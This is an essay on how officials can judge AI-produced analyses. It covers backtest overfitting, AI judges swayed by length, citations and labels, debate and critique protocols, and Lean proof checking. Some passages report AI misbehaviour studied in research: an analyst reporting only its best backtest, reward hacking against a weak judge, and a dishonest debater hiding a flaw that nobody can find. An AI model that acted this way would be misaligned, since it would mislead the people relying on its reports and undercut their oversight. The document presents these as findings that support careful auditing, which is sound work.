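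Investors usually test a trading strategy with a backtest, which calculates how much the strategy would have earned on past prices. They often judge the result by its Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of returns. The US stock market's long-run annual ratio is roughly 0.4, so a strategy with a ratio of 1 looks excellent.

David Bailey and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated how easily luck can produce such a figure. A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but over y years its measured annual ratio varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√y. If an analyst tries N independent worthless strategies and keeps the best, its expected ratio is approximately:

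[(1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(N × e))] ÷ √y

Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and z(q) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability q. For 45 strategies, the two z values are about 2.01 and 2.40, so the bracket is 0.423 × 2.01 + 0.577 × 2.40, or 2.24. Dividing by √5 for five years of data gives a Sharpe ratio of 1.0. In later years, the chosen strategy's expected return would equal the safe return.

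With 1,000 strategies, the expected best ratio is about 1.46. An AI analyst could test that many with little effort and report only the best backtest. Similar strategies count as fewer independent trials, as do regressions on the same data. Holding back some years of data for a final test doesn't help if the analyst tests on them again after each failure.

### The "virtue of complexity" dispute

In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) argued for using complex models to predict stock market returns. They proved, under their assumptions, that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, and reported that larger models did better on US stock market data. The theory of bias and variance seems to favour very simple models for this task, because market data has weak patterns and a lot of noise.

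Their largest models started from 15 predictors, such as the ratio of dividends to prices. They took the sine and cosine of random weighted sums of these predictors to produce up to 12,000 new variables, called random features. They fitted a regression on these variables to as few as 12 months of returns. With more variables than months, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. The method uses the set with the smallest coefficients, which keeps its forecasts from varying wildly. Error therefore peaks when the number of variables equals the number of months, and falls again as more variables are added. This pattern, called double descent, also occurs in neural networks.

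Kelly and colleagues tested their forecasts on later months. A strategy that used the forecasts to time investments performed well, but the reason is disputed.

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, showed that a forecast from so many variables is just a weighted average of the 12 returns in the training data. A month gets more weight if its predictors resembled today's. With random features, the similarity of two months depends on how far apart their predictors x are:

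similarity ≈ exp(−2 × squared distance between x now and x then)

Most of the predictors change slowly, so the months most similar to the current one are nearly always the most recent. The model therefore predicts that the market's recent trend will continue, which makes it a momentum strategy. When the predictors are volatile, every past month is less similar to the current one, so all the weights shrink and the strategy invests less. This combination happened to be profitable in the historical data.

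Nagel ran two tests to see whether the model had learned this from the returns. In the first, he altered the returns so that rises tended to precede falls. The model kept the same positive weights on recent months and lost money. In the second, he used a form of null data, removing most of the predictors' information about returns but keeping their slow movement and changing volatility. The model performed nearly as well as before. Both results suggest that the model's success did not come from finding predictive patterns among the 15 variables, even though it had passed an out-of-sample test.

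Daniel Buncic criticizes how Kelly and colleagues measured performance. They drew the random features 1,000 times, measured performance for each draw, and averaged the results. In *Simplified* (2025), Buncic averaged the forecasts first and then measured their performance, and the advantage of larger models disappeared. According to Nagel, Kelly and Malamud reply that averaging many small models in effect creates a large one. Green and Armstrong would call the same average simple, so the disagreement is partly about what "simple" means.

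Buncic also added an intercept, a constant that lets the model start from the average past return. According to *Virtue of Complexity* (2025), a set of lecture slides from Seoul National University, Kelly and Malamud reply that they left the intercept out so that the model would not simply learn the well-known momentum effect. If Nagel is right, the model became a momentum strategy even without the intercept.

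In *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the average of past returns predicted better than the large models. They also showed that double descent is weak evidence of learning. Even if none of the predictors has any value, error falls as the model gains more random features beyond the peak, because the useless coefficients shrink and the forecasts move closer to the plain average.

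The number of variables is also a poor measure of a model's complexity. Ridge regression, which Kelly and colleagues also used, adds a penalty z for large coefficients. Guo and colleagues measure what remains by the effective degrees of freedom:

effective degrees of freedom = 1 + the sum of d² ÷ (d² + z)

The sum has one term for each independent direction in which the predictors vary, and d² is the amount of variation in that direction. With no penalty, each term is 1, and a model with 15 predictors has 16 degrees of freedom. A model with 1,000 predictors and a penalty of a billion has only about one degree of freedom and is hardly more than an average. Elmore and Strauss (2025) found that heavily penalized forecasts from a 12-month window had a 97.5% correlation with the average return over the past 12 months.

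Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, maintain that the criticisms have little bearing on their theory or their empirical findings. They distinguish nominal from effective complexity themselves, and say that the objections help to explain how large models learn from small samples. (Kelly also works for AQR, an investment firm.)

The most recent work is consistent with a narrower version of their claim. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (Laguerre, 2026) derives the conditions under which random-feature models beat a forecast of zero. In some settings they never can, but in the others they can if the penalty is large enough, and a weaker signal requires a larger penalty. If the signal weakens after the model is built, the required penalty rises again, and having more features worsens the resulting distortion. A trading strategy that used this minimum penalty earned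 substantially more value than one based on short-term reversals.

Laguerre used a different baseline from Guo and colleagues, which may explain much of the difference between their conclusions. When the market has risen over the long run, a forecast of zero is easier to beat than the average of past returns. On present evidence, momentum and averaging best explain the original 12-month result, because Nagel's model performed almost as well without the information it was supposed to be using. That doesn't rule out gains from large, heavily penalized models where there are more data or a stronger signal, as there were in M5.

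### AI forecasters

AI forecasts have improved very quickly. Metaculus, a website that scores people's probability forecasts, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (December 2026) reports a statistical tie on questions from May to August 2026, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points. The bots couldn't have memorized the answers because the questions were about events that hadn't happened yet.

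This result supports using AI forecasts, but it doesn't show what made them good. A bot may search the news, write long arguments for and against, and average several attempts, or it may just ask a strong model for a number. To find out whether the extra steps help, a tester has to keep the model the same and vary the steps.

Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues tested how instructions affect forecasting accuracy in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025). In their first study, they tried 38 prompts on four models, and most made almost no difference. Telling a model to consider base rates (how often similar events have happened) helped slightly. Encouraging it to use Bayesian reasoning made its forecasts markedly worse, although an answer that works through Bayes's theorem would probably look more rigorous to an official.

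Experiments on whether longer reasoning improves calibration have had mixed results. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Romain Lacombe and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Letting the models reason at greater length made them more overconfident, while letting them search for evidence raised accuracy from about 49% to 89%. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Dongkeun Yoon and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to reason at length were better calibrated than similar models without that training in 33 of 36 comparisons.

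The tasks may account for the difference. A model can find a mistake in its own argument by thinking longer, but it can't work out what a panel of experts concluded if it doesn't have that information. Forecasting needs both reasoning and evidence, and neither calibration study tested forecasts of future events. All three experiments used older models, so the effect sizes may have changed.

Testing an AI analyst on past years is harder than testing an older forecasting program. If a labour office gives it wage records that stop in 2019 and asks for a forecast to 2024, its training data may already cover the pandemic and the inflation that followed. Unpublished outcomes are safer to test on, especially if they depend little on national events.

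Suppose the office ran a similar course ten years ago and assigned places by lottery. Its records show that the winners earned $1,800 more than the losers in the first year, then $1,500, $1,100, $800 and $500 more over the next four years. A forecast based on the first year's gain continuing unchanged would have predicted a five-year total of $9,000, but the actual total was $5,700. If the present gain of $1,912 faded at the same rate, the new programme would return about $1.41 for every dollar spent, not $2.22.

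## Using AI reviewers and proof checkers

Tracing claims, inspecting formulas and testing old forecasts all take time, so an official with a 40-page report may want to hand the job to another AI system. A second model can read every page, the code and the whole transcript for a few dollars. But the official still has to decide whether to believe the checker, so using one helps only if that decision is easier than judging the report directly.

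How easy it is depends on the kind of checker. An AI judge or reviewer reads the work and gives an opinion. In a critique or debate, models argue about the work before a judge, either a person or a weaker model. A proof checker is an ordinary program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the steps before it.

### Peer review among 150 AI analysts

Peer feedback reduced disagreement among the human teams in Menkveld and colleagues' finance project. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) repeated the design with 150 AI analysts, all running Claude models. Each analyst tested six hypotheses, such as whether trading volume had changed, on ten years of trading in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The analysts revised their work after written AI reviews, and again after seeing the five top-rated reports.

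After reading the reviews, 42% of the analysts switched to a different measure, but the spread of estimates hardly changed for any of the six hypotheses. Across all six, 28% of the analysts moved their estimates towards the median and 36% moved them away from it.

The top-rated reports had a much larger effect. Where analysts converged on a type of measure, the spread of estimates within that type fell by 80% to 99%. Much of this seems to have been copying. On trading volume, 87% of the analysts who had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those who had counted shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao found no analytical reason for these switches. The choice mattered because the typical estimate showed volume growing 6.1% a year in dollars but falling 4.6% a year in shares.

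Disagreement that remains after review can be legitimate. Dollars and shares are both reasonable measures of volume, so a good reviewer might have no reason to insist on either. The pilot also had no true answers to check against, so it can't show whether the reviews made any analysis more correct. The agreement that came from copying is more worrying, because an official who saw only the final reports could mistake it for independent confirmation.

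AI reviewers did better when they had something definite to check against. Gao and Xiao later built a system that reanalyses published papers, in which one agent writes the code and another checks it against an agreed list of specifications. Over ten papers, the checking agents recorded five errors serious enough to make results untrustworthy and about 40 other major ones. In one case, the code ran an invalid procedure labelled as a randomization test, and in another, the true effect contaminated a placebo test. Both errors would have produced plausible numbers, and the checking agent caught them before any person reviewed the code. The number of errors the agents missed is unknown.

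### What sways an AI judge

Bertran and colleagues' transcript auditor was an AI judge, a type of model that developers often use to score other models' answers. Some of the features that impress human readers also sway these judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which AI judges favoured their own answers and preferred longer answers more strongly than people do. Fake references and rich formatting swayed both AI and human judges. One illustration pairs the short, correct answer "3.8 > 3.11" with a longer one that begins "As we all know" and reverses the comparison.

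In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), four of six AI judges preferred answers with more diverse citations. This diversity raised an answer's chance of winning a comparison by 5 to 7.5 percentage points. People had the same preference, but it was weaker. Answers with more diverse citations may well be better, but the judges couldn't look the sources up, so they couldn't tell whether a source supported the answer or even existed.

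There is less evidence about the effect of a confident tone. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) lists tone as a possible bias, but uses the term for polite or emotional wording. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested a related cue by attaching labels to answers. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured answers labelled as an expert's over those labelled as an ordinary person's or a language model's. The judges didn't acknowledge the labels in their explanations, so an official reading those explanations would not have noticed the bias. Both models are now old, and current ones may be less easily swayed.

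A judge with such a preference can still score well on a test. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), AI judges compared answers to questions about images. When the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of cases, the judges chose correctly more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to half, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. A judge that ignored the image and always picked the more informative answer would score 68% on the first set and 50% on the second. An AI judge's record on other reports is therefore poor evidence of its accuracy if the more detailed reports were usually right.

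### Critique and debate, step by step

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A judge who couldn't find a flaw in 40 pages may be able to confirm it once somebody points to it. Applied to the training report, a debate might go like this:

1. A proposer argues that the course raised wages by $1,912.
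2. A critic objects that the trainees' wages had dropped just before they enrolled and would have recovered anyway.
3. The two may reply to each other for one or more rounds.
4. The judge checks what they have said and decides whether the conclusion is right.

Researchers usually compare this with "consultancy", in which one model argues for an answer and nobody argues against it.

Debate has helped human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while consultancy brought no improvement. Guessing between the two statements would score 50%, so the debates mainly corrected people's mistaken beliefs. Results for AI judges were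 mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for what separates success from failure. Their judges decided whether a stronger model's answers to programming and logic problems were right. The gains below are in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last two columns show how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

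| Debater and judge | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the two pairs where debate failed, the judges checked less after seeing a critic's criticism and tended to summarize it instead of testing it. The critics in those pairs were also no better than the judges at recognizing wrong answers. Because both weaknesses appeared in the same two pairs, the experiment can't show which matters more. The first gain in the table fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

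Where debate worked, nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds changed almost no verdicts. An overseer could therefore get most of the benefit by asking an independent model for one critique and then checking it. But Elasky and colleagues tested only problems with verifiable answers, and they call it a hypothesis that their results extend to questions that are harder to verify.

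Judges who find an argument hard to follow may do better when AI models cooperate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a method in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, but two stronger groups of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

Debate also affects what a model learns when developers train it on a judge's verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. Without a critic, the judge kept giving the model higher scores while its answers got worse. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when trained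 on the true answers.

In preliminary trials, critics wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but acknowledge that the limit also keeps a critic from explaining a complicated flaw.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Debate relies on the critic being able to locate the mistake. Suppose an argument has 200 steps and one is wrong. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 5% chance of finding it, and will usually conclude that the argument is sound. A critic who can't find it either may know that the conclusion is false but have nothing to show the judge. Similarly, a quick test can show that a large number isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder.

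*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can deliberately divide a question into parts so that one answer is wrong and neither side can feasibly work out which.

Their solution turns the critic into an estimator, who gives a probability that each part is right instead of solving it. The other debater, the prover, must then pick a part and argue that its probability is too high or too low. In the 200-step example, the estimator could give every step a 99.5% chance of being right, which implies one error somewhere in the argument. A prover who can't tell which step is wrong can't show that any estimate is mistaken, so hiding the flaw no longer wins the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent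 if the argument meets certain stability conditions. It is not yet known how often real analyses meet them.

Another approach is to train models to write arguments that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues trained models to produce solutions that a small model could verify, but Elasky and colleagues note that this method rewards legible reasoning more than true conclusions. A proof checker avoids this problem because it checks every step of a 200-step argument, but the argument must be written in formal code.

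### What Lean guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which a human or an AI can write a theorem and its proof. The software breaks every line into very basic steps and tests each one. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes the aim of formal proof as removing expertise and persuasion from the process. A proof's length, style and authorship don't affect the result. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem as written follows from the definitions and axioms in the code.

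The theorem as written may still differ from the one someone had in mind. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a spreadsheet never reports a negative cost for valid data, but defines "valid" so strictly that no data qualify. The theorem is then true because no valid data exist to contradict it, and Lean would accept the proof, but the proof would give no reason to rely on the spreadsheet.

A person has to read the formal statement, its definitions and its axioms, which is usually much less work than reading the proof. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, that meant reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages for one release of OpenAI results.

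The formal theorem can also cover less than the paper that accompanies it. In October 2026, OpenAI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long any algorithm must take to solve certain logic problems. Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) points out that the manuscript gives a faster running time than the formal proof. Either time refutes the hypothesis, but Lean checked only the slower one. In December, OpenAI published a Lean proof that a four-dimensional space can have the topology of a sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) notes that the checked theorem concerns one such space, while the six accompanying manuscripts claim infinitely many.

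Until recently, translating a proof into Lean took experts a long time, and AI translations were unreliable. Quanta Magazine reports that Meta's attempt to formalize 26 textbooks, published in May 2026, was "riddled with errors". By September, Claude agents had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code, and experts concluded that the translation worked. Formalizing also exposes mistakes in human work. The company Axiom Math found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers while formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that spans tens of thousands of pages.

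### An elaborate proof that is known to be correct

The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, implies that a wave can focus extremely sharply only for a brief time. The Chinese news site DoNews reports that OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in every dimension on 18 October 2026, using a newly constructed differential equation, and that a Lean version followed the next day. The proof also settles two other central problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, in every dimension.

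A non-specialist could not judge this proof by reading it, and its technical density is not evidence of whether it is right. The Lean proof avoids this problem because a mathematician can compare the formal statement with Sogge's conjecture and let the program check the thousands of inferences. The argument's complexity also contributed to the result, since simpler methods had settled only the two-dimensional case.

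Knowing that a theorem is true is different from understanding why. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organize groups to make sense of them.

The same model can also produce papers without such a guarantee. On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of results, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. About a third came with formal proofs, according to Quanta Magazine. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the repository's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". An overseer can look up which results have a Lean proof, but can't tell from how the papers read which are reliable.

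### What a proof checker could do for the training report

Part of the labour office's analysis is mathematics, and a program could verify it. Difference-in-differences, for example, rests on an identity:

estimate = true effect + (trainees' gain without the course − untrained workers' gain)

For the plain comparison's estimate of $1,900, the bracket is zero if the trainees' earnings would have kept pace with the untrained workers' without the training, and $1,900 if the trainees were only recovering from lost jobs. Lean could prove that the identity holds for every possible value of the bracket, but no proof can establish which value is correct, because that depends on what the trainees would have earned without the training.

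The same limit applies to physics. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, sometimes predict infinite speed. Scientific American writes that Lean certification "all but guarantees" the proof is correct, but also that infinite speed is impossible in nature. Real fluids therefore don't behave as the equations predict in those cases.

For the training report, the division looks like this:

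| Part of the report | What a program can verify | What needs evidence or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Return of $2.22 per dollar | Five years at $1,912, divided by $4,300, gives 2.22 | Whether the gain lasts five years |
| p-value of 0.01 | The formula follows from the model, and the code applies it correctly | Whether the model suits these workers |
| Table of specifications | The code ran every listed specification, and the table includes them all | Whether the list contains a sound comparison group |
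| Wage records | No person appears twice, and the totals agree | Whether the records show what people really earned |

Most of the checks in the middle column don't need Lean. Gao and Xiao used ordinary scripts to confirm that every analytical option had received a verdict and that the numbers in the final report came from the code. An AI agent gave the verdicts, rating 952 of 1,857 options valid, 281 invalid and 624 questionable. The scripts couldn't check whether any of these verdicts were correct.

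## Auditing one analysis in limited time

Programs can check arithmetic and proofs, but the official still has to decide whether to rely on the report. Suppose the official has two hours to decide and can use the 40-page report, the transcript, the wage file and an AI agent.

Two hours is too short to look for every error. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, gave 103 small teams of researchers up to seven hours to reproduce results from a published study, find coding errors and propose two further tests. A team of three could therefore spend 21 hours of skilled work on one study. Teams without AI found 1.70 major errors on average, teams with ChatGPT as an assistant found 0.74, and teams that had to work through ChatGPT found 0.23. The models dated from 2024, so the ranking may have changed since. With only two hours,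 the official should pick checks that could change the decision.

### The order of checks

| Minutes | Check | What would end the audit early |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | State the claim and what would refute it | The office would make the same decision whatever the answer |
| 15–45 | Trace the key numbers | No run produced one of them |
| 45–60 | Make a rough estimate independently | The two estimates differ tenfold and nobody can explain why |
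| 60–85 | Change the inputs | The conclusion stays the same after the official reverses the evidence |
| 85–105 | Compare with a fresh agent's results | The estimates fall on both sides of the break-even figure, for no reason the official can find |
| 105–120 | Compare with a simple baseline and decide | |

If the office would make the same decision whatever the answer, it doesn't need the report. If the audit ends early for any other reason in the table, the office can't rely on the report, but the course may still have worked.

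Renewal depends on the claim that the course raised wages by at least $860 a year for five years. That claim would be seriously doubtful if the trainees' wages had dropped just before they enrolled and the untrained workers' wages had not. Suppose the file covers only two years, so the official asks the archive for earlier wages and starts the fresh agent in the background. If the earlier wages arrive during the audit, the official checks them before anything else in the table.

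For tracing, the official should choose the $1,912, its interval and the $4,300, not a random sample of claims. Random checks lose value as a report gets longer, and Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how much. If a report has n claims, f of them false, and a reader checks b at random, the chance of missing every false claim is:

C(n − f, b) ÷ C(n, b)

If a report contains two false claims and a reader checks five claims at random, the chance of missing both false ones is 22% when the report has ten claims and 88% when 70 more true claims bring it to 80. A reader who was initially 50% confident that the report had no false claims should be 82% confident after the short report passes, but only 53% confident after the long one does. To reach 80% on the long report, the reader would have to check 40 claims.

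The rough estimate needs figures from outside the report. J-PAL, a research centre for randomized evaluations, describes the results of job training around the world as mixed, with positive but modest gains. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) found gains of 12% to 34% in randomized evaluations of programmes that screened low-wage workers and trained them for particular industries. If the analysis is right, the trainees would have earned $25,000 without the course, so the $1,912 is a gain of about 8%, which is believable. This is only weak support for the analysis, because wages that were recovering anyway could easily produce a false gain of the same size.

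The labour office's course supposedly returns $2.22 per dollar spent, which looks less ordinary. Year Up, an American programme, cost $23,135 per participant and raised earnings by $38,484 over five years, according to J-PAL. That is $1.66 per dollar before subtracting the cost (J-PAL calls this the net gain, which is actually $0.66). A cheap course might return $2.22, but the official now has a reason to question the five-year forecast.

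A colleague who hasn't seen the report should make this estimate, not the model that wrote it. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected rough estimates from 15 fairly small models. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%, whereas 30 answers without a shared error would have reduced it by at least 74%. They express the overlap as an effective number of independent answers:

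effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the share of the variation in errors that a model's answers to the same question have in common. Its median was 0.906, so 30 answers gave about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. Larger models may make smaller errors, but asking one again would still repeat any error its answers share.

### Changing the inputs

An official who doesn't know the right answer may still know how the answer should change when the data do. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. The tester compares related runs with each other instead of comparing one run with a known answer, as *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains. For the regression in the training report, some of the expected changes are exact:

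| Change to the wage file | What should happen to the $1,912 |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the rows, rename the columns or change the file format | It stays the same |
| Add $1,000 to every trainee's wage after the course | It rises to $2,912 |
| Swap the labels "trained" and "untrained" | It becomes −$1,912 |
| Delete the column showing who took the course | The AI analyst replies that it can't answer |

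Rerunning the saved code on the altered files tests only the code. To test the AI analyst, the official gives each one, with the original request, to a fresh copy of the AI. A fresh copy may choose a slightly different regression, so the official also needs a few runs on the unaltered file to see how much the results vary when the data stays the same.

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) made this comparison with AI agents that answer questions from biological data. After shuffling and renaming, the answers agreed 98% of the time, the same rate as after a plain rerun, so testing only harmless changes would have made the agents look dependable. But when the researchers removed the evidence for the expected answer, Claude agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit, and reversing the evidence often failed to change the answer.

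Other systems do follow the data. In *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (2026), an AI system kept proposing hypotheses from its own knowledge after researchers altered the data. A test on held-back data rejected most of its proposals, and the surviving findings matched the altered data.

*Not as Sweet by Another Name* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that file format, which should be irrelevant, changed the decisions of four document-reading systems in 41% of cases. The systems ran older or smaller models, such as GPT-4o. They also sometimes gave different answers when they reread the same file, so ordinary variation may explain part of the 41%.

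Labels can hint at the answer someone hopes for. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents received the same numbers under three sets of labels. The official could also keep the numbers and change the labels, calling the course "programme B" and the wages "score".

Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) combined harmless changes with null data in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*. They ran OpenAI's Codex 100 times on each of 11 datasets, with changes such as scrambled column names or a leading remark in the prompt, and 100 times on shuffled versions. Codex scored each answer from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). Across all the runs, six datasets didn't support a yes, but a single run could produce a yes on any of the 11. On a dataset about Californian schools, the average score was 55.8, but the scores overlapped too much with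 those from shuffled data to support a yes.

Five runs were enough to classify most of the datasets, though three borderline ones needed far more. Asking an agent how stable a result was did not replace the runs, because its predictions correlated at only 0.34 with what happened on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data.

By minute 85 the fresh agent's estimates should be ready. The simple baseline for the forecast is the office's earlier course, whose gain faded over five years. If the new gain fades the same way, the return is $1.41 per dollar.

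### What a pass is worth

A training report that uses the wrong comparison group would pass every test in the table of altered files. Bayes's theorem gives the value of such a pass:

chance the report is sound after a pass = (prior × pass rate of sound reports) ÷ (prior × pass rate of sound reports + (1 − prior) × pass rate of flawed reports)

Suppose the official starts with a 70% chance that the report is sound, and sound reports pass a check 95% of the time.

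| Flawed reports that pass | Chance the report is sound after a pass | Chance the report is sound after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 79% | 23% |
| 15% | 94% | 12% |

Sound reports pass at the same rate in every row, so the difference comes only from how often flawed ones fail. A check is useless if flawed reports pass it as often as sound ones, however long it takes. In practice, the official has to guess these rates unless someone has tried the check on reports with known flaws.

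How sure the official needs to be depends on the stakes. Bańka and Chudziak show that accepting a report is worthwhile if the chance that it is sound is at least L ÷ (V + L), where V is the value of accepting a sound report and L is the loss from accepting a flawed one. If a flawed report means that the course has no effect, the threshold is 1 divided by the return per dollar. At a return of $2.22 the threshold is 45%, so an official who is 70% sure the report is sound would renew anyway, and only a failed check could change the decision. At $1.41 the threshold is 71%, so a passed check could lead the same official to renew.

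### Why passes don't multiply

Three passed checks may not amount to three separate pieces of evidence, because they may all miss the same flaw. Suppose the 30% chance of a flaw is made up of a 20% chance of a bad comparison group and a 10% chance of a slip, such as a number from the wrong run. Suppose also that reports with slips pass a certain kind of check 15% of the time, while reports with a bad comparison group pass it 95% of the time, the same rate as sound reports.

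Passing one check raises the chance that the report is sound from 70% to 76%. Passing more checks of this kind can never raise it above 78% (70 ÷ 90), because a report with a bad comparison group is as likely to pass them as a sound one. Treating ten passes as independent, and using the 68% average pass rate of flawed reports for each, would wrongly give 98%.

Too much agreement can lower confidence. *Too good to be true* (2016), by Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, considers witnesses at a police line-up who pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. It also assumes a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, in which case 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses (calculated from the paper's figures). It then falls as more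 witnesses agree, because witnesses this unreliable would rarely all agree at a fair line-up, which makes bias more likely.

Rerunning an analysis on another company's model can also repeat the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

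After one clean rerun, the official would therefore learn more from the earlier wages than from ten further reruns.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Some analyses end in a very small probability. Suppose a safety assessment puts the chance of a fatal accident in the course's welding workshop at one in a million a year. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a figure like this is the probability of an accident if the argument behind it is sound. The office needs the overall probability:

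P(accident) = P(accident if sound) × P(sound) + P(accident if flawed) × P(flawed)

If an assessment puts the risk of an accident at one in a million, but has a 1% chance of a flaw, and the risk is 1% if there is one, the total risk is 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about one in ten thousand. That is a hundred times the stated risk, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. A more elaborate assessment that lowered the stated risk to one in a billion would barely change the total, unless it also made a flaw less likely. The correction is small for ordinary probabilities. For example, a stated risk of 10% would become 9.9%.

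Ord and colleagues use records of past mistakes to judge how likely an analysis is to be flawed. One study estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that leading ones do. Even in hospitals, where lives are at stake, about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involved a dose error. These rates don't transfer directly to a safety assessment, but they make a one-in-a-million chance of a flaw hard to believe.

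The main example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. One analysis used about 30 steps to put the risk from a hypothetical form of matter below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. Critics later found a gap in the argument, after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected limit was even lower, one in a trillion, so a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that a physicist put the probability of a black-hole disaster at a later collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning must be far larger than that.

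The risk if the argument is flawed is itself a guess, and Ord and colleagues concede that "we really have very little idea" what it is. In the welding example, raising it from 1% to 10% makes the total risk one in a thousand, while lowering it to one in a million leaves the total at one in a million. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using such guesses because people have to work with rough probabilities whenever they can't avoid a choice, and doing nothing is also an option. That is a good reason to make a guess, but it doesn't show that 1% is a better guess than 0.01%.

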